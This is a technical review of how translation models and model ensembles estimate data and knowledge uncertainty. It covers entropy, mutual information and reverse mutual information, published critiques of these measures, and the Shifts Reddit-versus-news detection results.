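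One comparison checked the total probability that a model gives to the 200 hypotheses from a wide beam. If the total is 0.3, a human reference should be among the hypotheses about 30% of the time. The researchers grouped sentences by this total and found that the model matched the human data very closely. If this also holds for narrow beams, it gives some support to a beam-based score, because most of such a score may come from −ln Z, where Z is the beam's total probability.

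A second comparison measured how similar two translations of the same sentence are. Two human translations into French had an average BLEU of 44.5 against each other, while two random samples from the model had 28.6. For German, the figures were 32.1 and 24.2. The model's samples therefore vary more than human translations do.

The two results are compatible because the beam test measures only how much probability lies inside the set. The probability outside it can have the right total and still be spread over many variants that no translator would write.

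The models trained on data with artificial copies show how this happens. When the training data contained few copies, random samples from the model contained too few exact copies. But the samples also contained partial copies, which the researchers had never put into the training data, and the two kinds together appeared at about the right rate. The model had moved some probability from sentences in the training data to similar ones outside it. Ott and colleagues suspect this is because neural translation models represent smooth functions, which can't easily give one sentence a high probability and its close neighbours none.

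Even on familiar text, the entropy of a translation model probably overstates the data uncertainty. A score from a small beam may overstate it less, because the beam contains more probable translations, which the model seems to fit better.

### What later studies found

Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), however, found in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* that most modern translation models give badly calibrated probabilities for individual tokens, even when the model sees the correct previous tokens. This means that the probabilities don't match how often the models are right. One main cause was the very inaccurate probability of the end marker, which affects the whole distribution because it determines how much probability goes to translations of each length. They reported that correcting the probabilities improved translation quality by up to 0.4 BLEU.

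The model learns to continue correct text, but in normal use it has to continue its own output, which may contain errors. *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes this mismatch, known as exposure bias. After an odd word, the model is working from a context that training didn't cover, and its next distribution may be odd as well.

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) compares the entropy of each word a language model generates with the model's estimate for real language. In a perfectly calibrated model, the entropy would stay constant throughout the text, but in GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, it rises.

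Cao, Valiant and Liang repeated the comparison with models of up to 72 billion parameters in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025). They gave each model the start of a human-written text, let it generate up to 1,024 tokens, and compared its entropy per token with its NLL on the human continuation. The entropy was much higher than the NLL, and the gap grew further into the text. For Wikipedia articles and stories, larger models did barely better than small ones. At that rate, reducing the error by a factor of ten might take about ten billion times as much data. The improvement was faster for computer code.

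Because KL divergence is never negative, the identity implies that the reference NLL is at least as high as the true entropy. If a model's entropy exceeds its reference NLL, it therefore also exceeds the true entropy, even though the true entropy is unknown. For these models and texts, using the model's entropy as a measure of data uncertainty overestimates it on average.

Translation should be less affected by this, because its outputs are short and constrained by the source sentence. Cao and colleagues also used random samples, which sometimes drift off course, whereas beam search mostly avoids improbable tokens. They tested models trained only to predict text, and found that further training to follow instructions lowers the entropy, and lowers it too much in the largest models.

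*Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* gives the best evidence that the score tracks ambiguity. It compares networks of the same design trained for translation and for grammar correction, where people agree more on the right answer. The grammar model gave its best hypothesis 40% of the probability on average. In translation, even the 1,000 hypotheses from a beam search together rarely covered half. Neither network used label smoothing in training, a common technique that moves a little of the target probability from the correct token to all the others, so smoothing can't explain the spread of probability.

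They also compared individual sentences in English-to-German translation, measuring how much human references for the same sentence differed and how much probability the model's 100 best hypotheses covered. The rank correlation was −0.53, so the model tended to spread its probability more widely where translators disagreed more. Sentence length explains part of this, but the pattern also appeared among sentences of similar length. A correlation of this size suggests that the score reflects data uncertainty and much else. The test used news text, so it doesn't show whether the relationship holds for unfamiliar sentences.

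### Shifted sentences

The training loss weights each source sentence by its probability, p(x). A kind of sentence that never occurs has zero weight, so the model could assign it any output distribution without changing the loss. The distribution it assigns depends on how the network generalizes from other sentences.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a simple example of this. Inputs are either 0 or 1, but every training example has input 0, and a separate fair coin flip decides each example's label. Input 1 always has the same label, which was decided by a single hidden coin flip. Training examples with input 0 provide no information about that flip, no matter how many there are.

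The data uncertainty at input 1 is zero, because someone who knew the hidden flip could predict the label with certainty. But a forecaster who reasons perfectly from the training data must give each label probability 0.5, so the forecast's entropy is 0.693, the maximum. Even an ideal predictive distribution can therefore have high entropy where there is no data uncertainty. A trained network might also predict 0.5, or it might favour one label for no good reason.

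Translation data are rarely this extreme, since a large corpus contains a little of almost everything. Young also considers a noisy version in which a small share of the training examples have input 1. The number of examples needed then grows as that share shrinks. If one sentence pair in a million uses "no cap" in its slang sense, a model trained on a hundred thousand pairs will learn almost nothing about it.

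Suppose that translators who know the slang translate "no cap" one way 98% of the time and another way 2% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.098. A model might split its probability evenly between the slang meaning and a remark about headwear, for a score of 0.693. That is higher than the 0.611 for "I was tired", although the slang phrase has far less data uncertainty. A model that gives the headwear translation a probability of 0.98 and an alternative 0.02 would score 0.098, which equals the true data uncertainty.

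Malinin and colleagues found that single models tend to score Reddit comments higher than news. The difference could come partly from higher data uncertainty, since comments often lack context and a translator may have to guess what the writer meant, and partly from error in the models' probabilities. The reference NLL can't separate the two because it contains only their sum, H(P) + KL(P‖Q). Several independent human translations of each comment would help by showing how much good translators differ.

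Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the broader point that such situations make it hard both to predict and to judge how uncertain the prediction is. For example, someone can estimate a coin's bias from a series of tosses and say how reliable the estimate is. But if another person may swap the coin between tosses, the earlier tosses no longer support the estimate or the judgment of its reliability.

### What "aleatoric" refers to

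Whether a single model's score measures aleatoric uncertainty also depends on what "aleatoric" means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways.

In the strictest sense, aleatoric uncertainty means randomness in the world. Very little in translation is aleatoric in this sense. For example, the person who said "I was tired" was a man or a woman, and the translator doesn't know which. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that even a coin flip is predictable to Laplace's demon, an imagined being that knows the position and motion of every particle.

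The second meaning depends on the setting, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman define as the inputs, the outputs, the available models and the distribution of the data. If the input is only the sentence, the uncertainty of 0.611 about the speaker's gender is aleatoric. Adding the gender to the input would remove this uncertainty, but richer inputs give the model more to learn and so increase epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* similarly defines aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the true probabilities given the input.

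Definitions differ on whether uncertainty caused by too simple a model counts as irreducible. Suppose two kinds of sentence are equally common, one with true probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the other with 0.05 and 0.95. A word in the sentence tells them apart, but the model is too simple to use it. Even with unlimited data, the model predicts 0.5 and 0.5, so its entropy stays at 0.693, while the true entropy is 0.199 for both kinds. Hüllermeier and Waegeman would call the difference epistemic, because a better type of model would remove it. Bickford Smith and colleagues define irreducible uncertainty as what a given learning method would have left after unlimited data, which here is the full 0.693.

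In the third sense, which Malinin and colleagues use for single models, aleatoric uncertainty is the entropy of one model's prediction. This definition is practical because anyone with access to the model can estimate the entropy without knowing the true distribution.

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers often conflate such meanings. They distinguish the entropy of the process that produced the training data, the entropy of the process that produced the test data, and the average entropy of a model's current predictions. In the Shifts translation test, the training data are the translations the model learned from, and the test data are Yandex's translations of the corrected Reddit comments. The model makes its predictions from the original comments. "Data uncertainty" could refer to any of the three entropies, and there is no reason to expect them to be equal.

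They propose to stop sorting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic, and to start instead from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong. The next step is to estimate how much a specific way of collecting data would reduce the expected loss. For example, a translation service could estimate how much it would gain from a thousand more translated Reddit comments.

Young keeps the word "aleatoric" but divides epistemic uncertainty into the part that more data of the same kind would remove and the part that only data from elsewhere would remove. If the training corpus is parliamentary debates, the uncertainty caused by missing slang belongs mostly to the second part. Two common claims about epistemic uncertainty are that it equals mutual information, the standard measure of disagreement between models, and that more training data removes it. Young proves that these can't both hold in general.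 In the example with the hidden coin, the mutual information stays at 0.693 no matter how many examples with input 0 the training data contain.

A defender of the usual definition could reply that "reducible" means reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same. Young answers that this abandons the definition researchers use in practice, for example when they send uncertain cases for more sampling. This seems right, and it matters for Shifts because its new data are meant to differ from the training data.

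### A defence of the Shifts label

Malinin and Gales define data uncertainty as intrinsic to the task, but they also call the average entropy of an ensemble's members "expected data uncertainty". The two uses are consistent if each member's entropy is a conditional estimate, meaning what the data uncertainty would be if that member's probabilities were correct. A single model then provides one such estimate. Similarly, statisticians fit a line to data and use the scatter around it to estimate the noise. The result is reasonably called an estimate of the noise even though it depends on the line.

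Young's example supports this defence. Input 1 has two possible accounts, one for each result of the hidden flip, and each predicts its label with certainty. Someone who picks the wrong account gets the label wrong but is right that the data uncertainty is zero. So a model can estimate data uncertainty well without predicting well, as long as the plausible accounts agree on how much randomness there is. But a trained network may not resemble either account. If it predicts 0.5 for each label, its entropy reflects missing knowledge.

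Hüllermeier and Waegeman also partly support the label. They describe entropy as closer to aleatoric than to epistemic uncertainty because it measures how predictable an outcome is under a given distribution. But they point out that a single distribution can't distinguish a coin known to be fair from a coin about which nothing is known, since heads has a probability of 0.5 in both cases. A single translation model has the same problem when it splits its probability between two translations.

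Decent evidence supports the conditional reading on familiar text. Random samples from a translation model reproduce known word frequencies, and the model's spread increases as translators disagree more. Malinin and colleagues call the score "a measure of" data uncertainty, which leaves room for error.

The defence is weakest for Reddit comments, where the benchmark relies on the score. Nobody has shown that a model's entropy rises with the ambiguity of such comments, and the score may detect them partly because the model's probabilities for them are wrong. A more accurate name for the score would be "the model's estimate of data uncertainty".

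## What the score measures for an ensemble

For an ensemble, the score uses the members' averaged probabilities. Ignoring length normalisation, it approaches the entropy of the ensemble's predictive distribution, under the same conditions on samples, weights and beam as for a single model. Malinin and Gales call this entropy the total uncertainty. If the ensemble averages its members' probabilities per sentence, total uncertainty equals the members' average entropy plus a measure of their disagreement. Researchers dispute whether these two parts measure data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty.

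### How disagreement enters the score

Let P̄ be the average of the members' distributions P₁ to P_M. Drawing an output from P̄ is the same as picking a member at random and drawing an output from that member. The ensemble's expected NLL on its own outputs is therefore an average over members:

H(P̄) = −Σ P̄(y) ln P̄(y) = (1/M) Σₘ [−Σ Pₘ(y) ln P̄(y)]

The expression in brackets is the expected NLL when member m produces the outputs and the ensemble scores them. By the identity for expected NLL, it equals H(Pₘ) + KL(Pₘ‖P̄), so

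H(P̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(Pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(Pₘ‖P̄)

The left side is the total uncertainty. On the right, the average entropy stands for data uncertainty, and the average divergence is the mutual information between the output and the choice of member. Mutual information measures how much we learn, on average, about which member produced an output by seeing that output. If all members make the same prediction, we learn nothing, and the mutual information is zero. Otherwise it is positive, and the total uncertainty is higher than the average entropy.

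Disagreement between members affects the score because the ensemble averages their probabilities before taking the logarithm. If one member gives a translation a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the NLL is 0.693, whereas the first member alone would have an NLL of 0.105. Averaging the members' separate entropies does not measure this disagreement, because each member's entropy depends only on its own predictions.

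### Three sentences and two members

Suppose that two members translate three sentences, each with two possible translations. For "I was tired", both members assign equal probability to the masculine and feminine versions. For "no cap", one member assigns more probability to the slang meaning and the other to the literal meaning about headwear. For "The debate is closed", both assign more probability to the more common wording than to the rarer one.

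| Sentence | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average entropy | Mutual information | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I was tired" | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| "no cap" | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| "The debate is closed" | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |

Total uncertainty can't distinguish the speaker's unknown gender in "I was tired" from the unfamiliar slang in "no cap". This matters to a service that passes uncertain sentences to a human, who may know the slang but can't tell the speaker's gender.

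One member's entropy is 0.325 for both "no cap" and "The debate is closed", but the ensemble's score differs between them. This is the main reason to expect the ensemble's score to detect unfamiliar text better than a single model's score. However, a news article full of sentences like "I was tired" would score as high as a Reddit thread full of slang.

### Three averages that are easy to confuse

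With an ensemble, a program has to choose both where the outputs come from and whose probabilities to score them with. Three of the possible averages look alike in code but measure different things:

| Source of the outputs | Scored by | "I was tired" | "no cap" | "The debate is closed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ensemble | The ensemble | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Each member | The same member | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
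| The ensemble | Every member, then averaged | 0.693 | 1.204 | 0.325 |

The ensemble's average NLL on its own outputs is the total uncertainty, while the average entropy is the mean of each member's average NLL on its own outputs. The members' mean NLL on the ensemble's outputs is larger than both whenever the members disagree. For "no cap", each translation has an NLL of 0.105 under one member and 2.303 under the other, so this mean is 1.204.

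This value also follows from the identity for expected NLL. If outputs come from P̄ and member m scores them, the expected NLL is H(P̄) + KL(P̄‖Pₘ). The average over members is the total uncertainty plus the average divergence from the ensemble to its members. Malinin and Gales introduced this average divergence as a measure of disagreement and named it reverse mutual information (RMI) because it reverses the direction of the divergence in mutual information. For "no cap", the total uncertainty is 0.693 and the RMI is 0.511, which add up to 1.204.

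The same number also equals the average entropy plus the expected pairwise divergence. The ensemble's outputs are those of a randomly chosen member, so the members' mean NLL is an average over all pairs in which one member produces an output and one, possibly the same one, scores it. Two members form four such pairs. The divergence is zero for the two pairs of a member with itself and 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) = 1.758 for the other two, so the average is 0.879. Adding the average entropy of 0.325 gives 1.204. The expected pairwise divergence is therefore the sum of mutual information and RMI, here 0.368 + 0.511.

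A program can easily compute the wrong average. If it stores the NLLs in a table with one row per member and one column per hypothesis, averaging each column gives the members' mean NLL. To get total uncertainty, the program has to convert the NLLs back into probabilities, average those over the members, and take the negative logarithm of each average.

The members' mean NLL isn't necessarily a worse detector, because it separates "I was tired" from "no cap", which total uncertainty can't do. But a single member that assigns a very low probability can dominate the mean. If the members gave "no cap" probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, total uncertainty would still be 0.693, but the mean NLL would rise from 1.204 to 3.454. Mutual information can't grow like this because it never exceeds ln M, the uncertainty about which of the M members produced an output.

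### Estimating disagreement for whole sentences

With two possible translations, all of these quantities are exact sums. For real sentences they need samples, and the source of the samples determines the cost. Mutual information is

(1/M) Σₘ Σ Pₘ(y) ln [Pₘ(y) / P̄(y)]

The inner sum weights each output by Pₘ(y), so estimating mutual information directly requires separate outputs from each member. A translation service normally runs its members together to produce one shared set of outputs, so the direct estimate would take M additional runs.

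RMI weights outputs by P̄(y) instead, so the ensemble's own outputs are enough. The service has already computed each member's probabilities for these outputs, because it needed them for the average. For S random outputs, the estimate is

RMI ≈ (1/S) Σₛ [ln P̄(yₛ) − (1/M) Σₘ ln Pₘ(yₛ)]

Reverse mutual information (RMI) is the members' mean NLL minus the ensemble's NLL on the same outputs. For a beam, Malinin and Gales weight the outputs by π_b instead of averaging them equally, and divide by length as they do for entropy. In their translation tests, RMI was generally the best of the disagreement measures.

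In principle, a program could also estimate mutual information from the ensemble's outputs by giving each output an additional weight of Pₘ(y) / P̄(y). With per-token averaging, however, this ratio is a product over all tokens and can vary enormously between long outputs, so a few outputs would dominate the estimate.

Malinin and Gales offer a substitute that takes less computation. They compute the mutual information for the next token alone at each step of the ensemble's outputs, then add up the values. They point out that the result doesn't converge to the mutual information of the whole sentence. In the example of the formal and informal greetings, each step has a mutual information of 0.368, so the sum is 0.736. The correct value for per-sentence averaging is about 0.51, the total uncertainty of 1.165 minus the average entropy of 0.650. The sum is too high because it counts much of the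 same disagreement twice. After *Privet*, the informal member is already the likely source, so the pronoun adds little information about which member produced the sentence.

Per-token averaging also breaks the decomposition. Suppose one member of a two-member ensemble gives two opening words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. After the opening it gives 0.9, each member assigns equal probability to 20 continuations. After the other opening, it assigns probability 1 to one of those 20. Each member's entropy is then 0.325 + 0.9 × ln 20 = 3.02. The entropy of the per-token ensemble is only 2.78, because averaging gives each member equal weight after either opening, even the one to which it assigned only 0.1. The "total" is therefore lower than the data uncertainty it is supposed to include.

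This example is contrived, but it shows that the decomposition is only an approximation for ensembles that average per token, as Fairseq's do.

### Where the decomposition comes from

Splitting entropy into an average entropy and mutual information is a standard result in information theory. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) applied it to Bayesian neural networks with an additional random input that lets the network represent noise in the data. They reasoned that if the network's weights are fixed, the remaining entropy comes only from noise. Averaging this entropy over plausible weights gives the aleatoric part, and subtracting that average from the total entropy gives the epistemic part.

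They also connected the epistemic part to active learning, in which a program chooses which examples to learn from next. Mutual information equals the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights from seeing the correct answer for an input. Choosing inputs with high mutual information should therefore help the program learn quickly.

One of their tests used 750 points from a noisy curve, with most of the points in three clusters. Mutual information was highest between the clusters, where data were scarce, but total uncertainty did not distinguish these regions. They then compared choosing new data by mutual information with choosing it by total uncertainty. After 150 rounds, mutual information had led to better predictions in two of three small problems, with a test log-likelihood of −1.79 against −1.92 in one and 1.18 against 0.57 in the other. The results were about equal in the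 third.

These problems had only one or two output variables, and the decomposition changed when Depeweg and colleagues used other approximations to the Bayesian posterior. Still, a 2026 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describes the approach as standard for active learning, deciding when a model should abstain, and detecting inputs unlike the training data.

### Conflict and ignorance

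Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed criticism in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They accept the mathematics but doubt that mutual information measures a lack of knowledge.

Suppose the members of a very large ensemble translate "I was tired", and their probabilities for *ustal* are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a common way to represent complete ignorance. The average entropy is then 0.5 and the mutual information is 0.193. If half of the members were instead certain of *ustal* and the other half were certain of *ustala*, the mutual information would be 0.693, the highest possible value for two outcomes.

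The divided ensemble arguably contains more information, because all of its members predict that the sentence has only one correct translation. Yet its "epistemic" uncertainty is more than three times as high. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance.

Their second complaint is that mutual information changes when all members shift their probabilities by the same amount. Two members at 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.020, while two at 0.75 and 0.95, which are just as far apart, have 0.042. This complaint seems less damaging than the first, since going from 0.75 to 0.95 cuts the probability of the less likely translation by a factor of five, from 0.25 to 0.05. Whether equal gaps in probability should give equal scores depends on what the measure is used for.

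When the members' probabilities spread out around an unchanged average, mutual information must rise, because total uncertainty stays constant while the members' average entropy falls. Wimmer and colleagues also state, incorrectly, that mutual information can fail to rise in this case, but their example moves the average from 0.7 to 0.5. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats the incorrect claim.

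They have a stronger case when they question whether the two parts should add up to the total. With two possible translations, total uncertainty can't exceed 0.693. If the average entropy is 0.6, at most 0.093 is left for mutual information, however little the members have learned. At the start of training, a learner's total and epistemic uncertainty should arguably both be at their maximum. If those maximums are equal, nothing is left for aleatoric uncertainty, even when the task is ambiguous.

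This ceiling is less of a problem in translation, because a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens allows an entropy of up to 10.6 at each step. The limit of ln M is more restrictive. With per-sentence averaging, it applies to a whole sentence of any length, so average entropy would make up most of a long sentence's total uncertainty.

### What "total" leaves out

Total uncertainty includes only the uncertainty in each member's predictions and the disagreement among members. Like a single model's entropy, it does not penalize a mistake that all members share.

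*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to mutual information's use of the ensemble average. Ideally, epistemic uncertainty would measure how far a model's prediction is from the truth. Mutual information measures how far each member's prediction is from the ensemble's average, as if that average were the truth. For "no cap", the average is an even split, which neither member predicts.

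They propose treating each member in turn as the possible truth and comparing every other member with it. The epistemic part is the expected pairwise divergence, and the total is the members' mean NLL. For "no cap", this gives a total of 1.204 (0.325 + 0.879) instead of 0.693 (0.325 + 0.368).

Malinin and Gales wrote that only mutual information separates "cleanly" into total and data uncertainty. Schweighofer and colleagues call this claim an error. Both positions are defensible because they rest on different definitions of total uncertainty. Only mutual information separates this way when the total is the entropy of the ensemble's prediction, but the pairwise divergence does so equally well when the total is the members' mean NLL.

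The choice made little difference to the totals in their tests on photographs. They measured detection by ROC-AUC, the probability that a random shifted input scores higher than a random in-domain one. For an ensemble of separately trained networks, the new total raised ROC-AUC from 70.3% to 70.9% on objects outside the training categories. On photographs selected to fool classifiers, it raised ROC-AUC from 88.7% to 89.2%, but the pairwise divergence alone did slightly worse than mutual information (88.0% against 89.0%).

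*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, generalises the argument. It starts from the expected NLL that the true model would give to the outputs of the model in use. Nobody knows the true model, so the measure depends on which model makes the predictions and what stands in for the true model. There are three options for each, which gives nine measures.

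If the ensemble's average makes the predictions and is also treated as the true distribution, all of its entropy counts as aleatoric and the epistemic part is zero. If a randomly chosen member makes the predictions instead, the total is the same, but part of it is mutual information. For "no cap", the total of 0.693 is entirely aleatoric in the first case and splits into 0.325 and 0.368 in the second.

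Suppose a single network were trained to copy the ensemble's averaged predictions perfectly. The network and the ensemble would give every sentence the same score, but under the Shifts benchmark's labels, that score would be "data uncertainty" for the network and "total uncertainty" for the ensemble. The label therefore describes how the probabilities were produced, which nobody can determine from the score alone.

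Other proposals replace entropy. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) generalises the decomposition to penalties other than NLL. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) measures uncertainty separately for each possible outcome, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* uses a variance-based version of this. For the slang translation of "no cap", the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.16 is epistemic. Shifting all members' predictions by the same amount leaves the epistemic part unchanged. But a sentence has an enormous number of possible translations, most with tiny probabilities, so the label-wise method would probably have to work token by token.

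### The effect of ensemble size

An ensemble of three, as in the Shifts translation test, is also a small sample of the models that training could have produced. Suppose that half of all training runs produce a model that gives the slang meaning of "no cap" a probability of 0.9, and the other half produce one that gives it 0.1. A very large ensemble would have a mutual information of 0.368. Three members all agree a quarter of the time, and their mutual information is then zero. The rest of the time they split two to one, and it is 0.332. The average is 0.249, so an ensemble of three underestimates the disagreement by about a third on average, and its total uncertainty is too low by the same 0.119.

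*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further restriction on small ensembles, for which some combinations of average entropy and mutual information are impossible whatever the members predict. For example, if three members choose between two options and their total uncertainty is 0.085, their mutual information can be at most 0.019. The mutual information reaches this maximum when two members are certain of one option and the third gives the other option a probability of 0.05.

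In an ensemble of sixty, one member could be certain of the other option while the remaining 59 are certain of the first. The total would again be 0.085, but all of it would be mutual information. With only three members, one certain dissenter raises the total to 0.637, so the members can disagree slightly only if at least one of them is unsure.

Christensen and colleagues show that this restriction matters only where the average entropy is below ln 2 divided by the number of members, or 0.231 for three members. They prove the exact shape of the boundary for two outcomes and support it with simulations for more than two. Whole translations usually have much higher entropy, but a confident model's entropy at individual tokens is often below this level.

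Christensen and colleagues link this to a known problem, epistemic collapse, in which measured disagreement shrinks as networks get larger, even if the training data remain limited. In their tests on small images, the share of mutual information in total uncertainty fell to about 20% for the largest networks. Larger networks make more confident predictions, and disagreement between confident predictions is hard to measure with a small ensemble. Adding members raised the share. They don't consider this measurement problem the only cause of the collapse.

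### How well the two parts separate

If average entropy and mutual information measure different things, they should be able to vary independently. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested this for twelve methods, including ensembles, on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The rank correlation between the two estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across the methods. On CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that the two estimates hardly capture different kinds of uncertainty.

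Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training data, so models know less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, based on how strongly human disagreement about the labels correlated with the models' epistemic uncertainty under a related decomposition. They also found a correlation as low as 0.15 between two estimates from unrelated methods, so high correlations are not inevitable on these data.

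De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reply that correlation is the wrong test. They prove that if the true data and knowledge uncertainty are correlated across a dataset, accurate estimates of them must be correlated too. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) accepts this reply. But the proof doesn't establish how strong the correlation should be, so it doesn't explain a value of 0.9 where the true one might be 0.45. The 0.45 may itself be too low, since noise in either measurement weakens a correlation.

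De Jong and colleagues propose a better test, which is to change one kind of uncertainty and check whether the estimate of the other stays constant. They changed knowledge uncertainty by training models on between 1% and 100% of the data, and data uncertainty by randomly shuffling a growing share of the labels. Deep ensembles with the entropy decomposition were among the best methods. Their mutual information fell reliably as the training data grew and changed relatively little as the labels got noisier.

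The average entropy did worse because it usually rose with more training data, when it should have stayed constant. In the entropy decomposition, the correlation between average entropy and the change in knowledge uncertainty was about 0.6. An ensemble trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern. Mutual information passed both parts of the test, but average entropy still changed with knowledge uncertainty.

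In an earlier, similar experiment with ensembles of ten networks, Wimmer and colleagues found that average entropy on CIFAR-10 fell as the training data grew. De Jong and colleagues may have found the opposite because they trained for more rounds on the smaller datasets, which can make networks overconfident and so lower their entropy. In both studies, the supposed measure of data uncertainty changed even though the ambiguity of the task stayed the same.

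Unfamiliar inputs cause the same problem. Wimmer and colleagues trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them random polygons. The ensemble's total uncertainty rose, as it should, but the increase was in both average entropy and mutual information. With another Bayesian method, almost all of the increase was in mutual information. So the way total uncertainty divides between the two depends on the method as well as the input.

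How strongly the two estimates correlate depends on the data. Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) found strong correlations between many uncertainty measures on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but mostly weak ones on images from an unrelated dataset. Total uncertainty and average entropy were better than the disagreement measures at telling unfamiliar datasets from familiar ones, and a disagreement measure was best in only one of sixteen comparisons. On corrupted versions of familiar images, disagreement worked better at intermediate levels of corruption, and the measures were about equal at the highest level.

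These results come from image classifiers, and the balance may differ in translation because a sentence can have many good translations. The results still show that average entropy can contain useful information about unfamiliar inputs, which it shouldn't if it measured only the ambiguity of the task. They also suggest using total uncertainty to detect shifted data, because it includes the signal whichever part the signal appears in.

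### The case for keeping the decomposition

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) uses mutual information despite its known drawbacks, citing its strong conceptual basis and its success in active learning and in detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues defend it on narrower grounds. They argue that mutual information can be a very inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. They say it is better understood as an approximation of how much the next observation would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, which is why it can still help to choose training data.

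This reading also answers part of the criticism from Wimmer and colleagues. If half of the members are certain of *ustal* and half of *ustala*, one correct translation shows which half is right, whereas it rules out very little if the members' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Mutual information is higher for the divided ensemble because a single example would reveal more about which members are right, even though that ensemble arguably contains more knowledge to begin with.

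*Position* recommends starting from a practical task, such as deciding when a model should abstain, and choosing whichever estimates work, without insisting that one is aleatoric and another epistemic. The ensemble's score in the Shifts benchmark fits this approach because it uses only total uncertainty. If some knowledge uncertainty ends up in the average entropy instead of the mutual information, the total doesn't change, because it is the sum of the two.

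## The Shifts translation test: single models against an ensemble

If disagreement between models helps detect unfamiliar text, an ensemble's averaged NLL should detect it better than a single model's. The ensemble did better in the Shifts translation test, but by less than one percentage point. An ensemble also differs from a single model in other ways, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from disagreement.

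### The models and the data

Malinin and colleagues trained three models on the WMT'20 English-Russian corpus, which contains 62 million sentence pairs. Each model uses Transformer-Big, a standard large architecture for translation. The three models form the ensemble, and each also serves as a single-model baseline. Every system keeps a beam of five hypotheses per sentence.

There are two test sets, one for development and one for the final evaluation. Each combines news with Reddit comments:

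| Test data | Source | Sentences | English words per sentence | Russian words per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, in-domain | Newstest'19 | 1,997 | 24.5 | 24.7 |
| Development, shifted | Reddit, from an earlier benchmark | 1,362 | 17.2 | 16.5 |
| Evaluation, in-domain | GlobalVoices news | 3,000 | 25.1 | 24.1 |
| Evaluation, shifted | Reddit, newly collected | 3,063 | 16.1 | 16.4 |

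Yandex's translation team also marked seven kinds of anomaly in the Reddit sentences: slang, emojis, markup such as usernames, and unusual punctuation, spelling, capitalisation or grammar. One sentence can have several.

A good uncertainty score wouldn't necessarily separate shifted sentences from in-domain ones perfectly. Malinin and colleagues point out that a model may translate some shifted sentences well, and should then be confident about them. It may also struggle with rare kinds of in-domain sentences.

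### Separating Reddit from news

A detector flags every sentence whose score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more Reddit comments but also flags more news by mistake. The ROC curve plots the share of Reddit comments caught against the share of news wrongly flagged, across all thresholds. The area under this curve, the ROC-AUC, equals the probability that a random Reddit comment scores higher than a random news sentence.

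The ROC-AUC can therefore be computed by counting pairs. Suppose three Reddit comments score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three news sentences score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The first two comments score higher than all three news sentences, and the third scores higher than only one. The comment scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 77.8%. Doubling all the scores would not change the ROC-AUC, because it depends only on their order.

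Malinin and colleagues report these results for the averaged NLL:

| Test set | Single models | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 68.90% ± 0.28 | 69.30% |
| Evaluation | 79.18% ± 0.63 | 80.10% |

The evaluation set has about 9.2 million pairs of a Reddit comment and a news sentence. The ensemble's 0.92-point gain means it orders about 85,000 more of these pairs correctly than the average single model does.

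The figures after the ± are standard deviations across the three members. The ensemble has none because there was only one ensemble. None of three numbers can be more than 1.41 standard deviations above their mean, so the best member reached at most 80.07% on the evaluation set and about 69.30% on the development set. The ensemble therefore beat all of its members on the evaluation set and at least roughly matched the best one on the development set.

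The gain might have been different on other sentences. By a standard approximation, the choice of sentences gives each ROC-AUC a standard error of about 0.6 points on the evaluation set and 0.9 on the development set. The standard error of the gain should be smaller, because the same sentences affect both systems in similar ways. Resampling the sentences many times and recomputing the gain each time would estimate that error.

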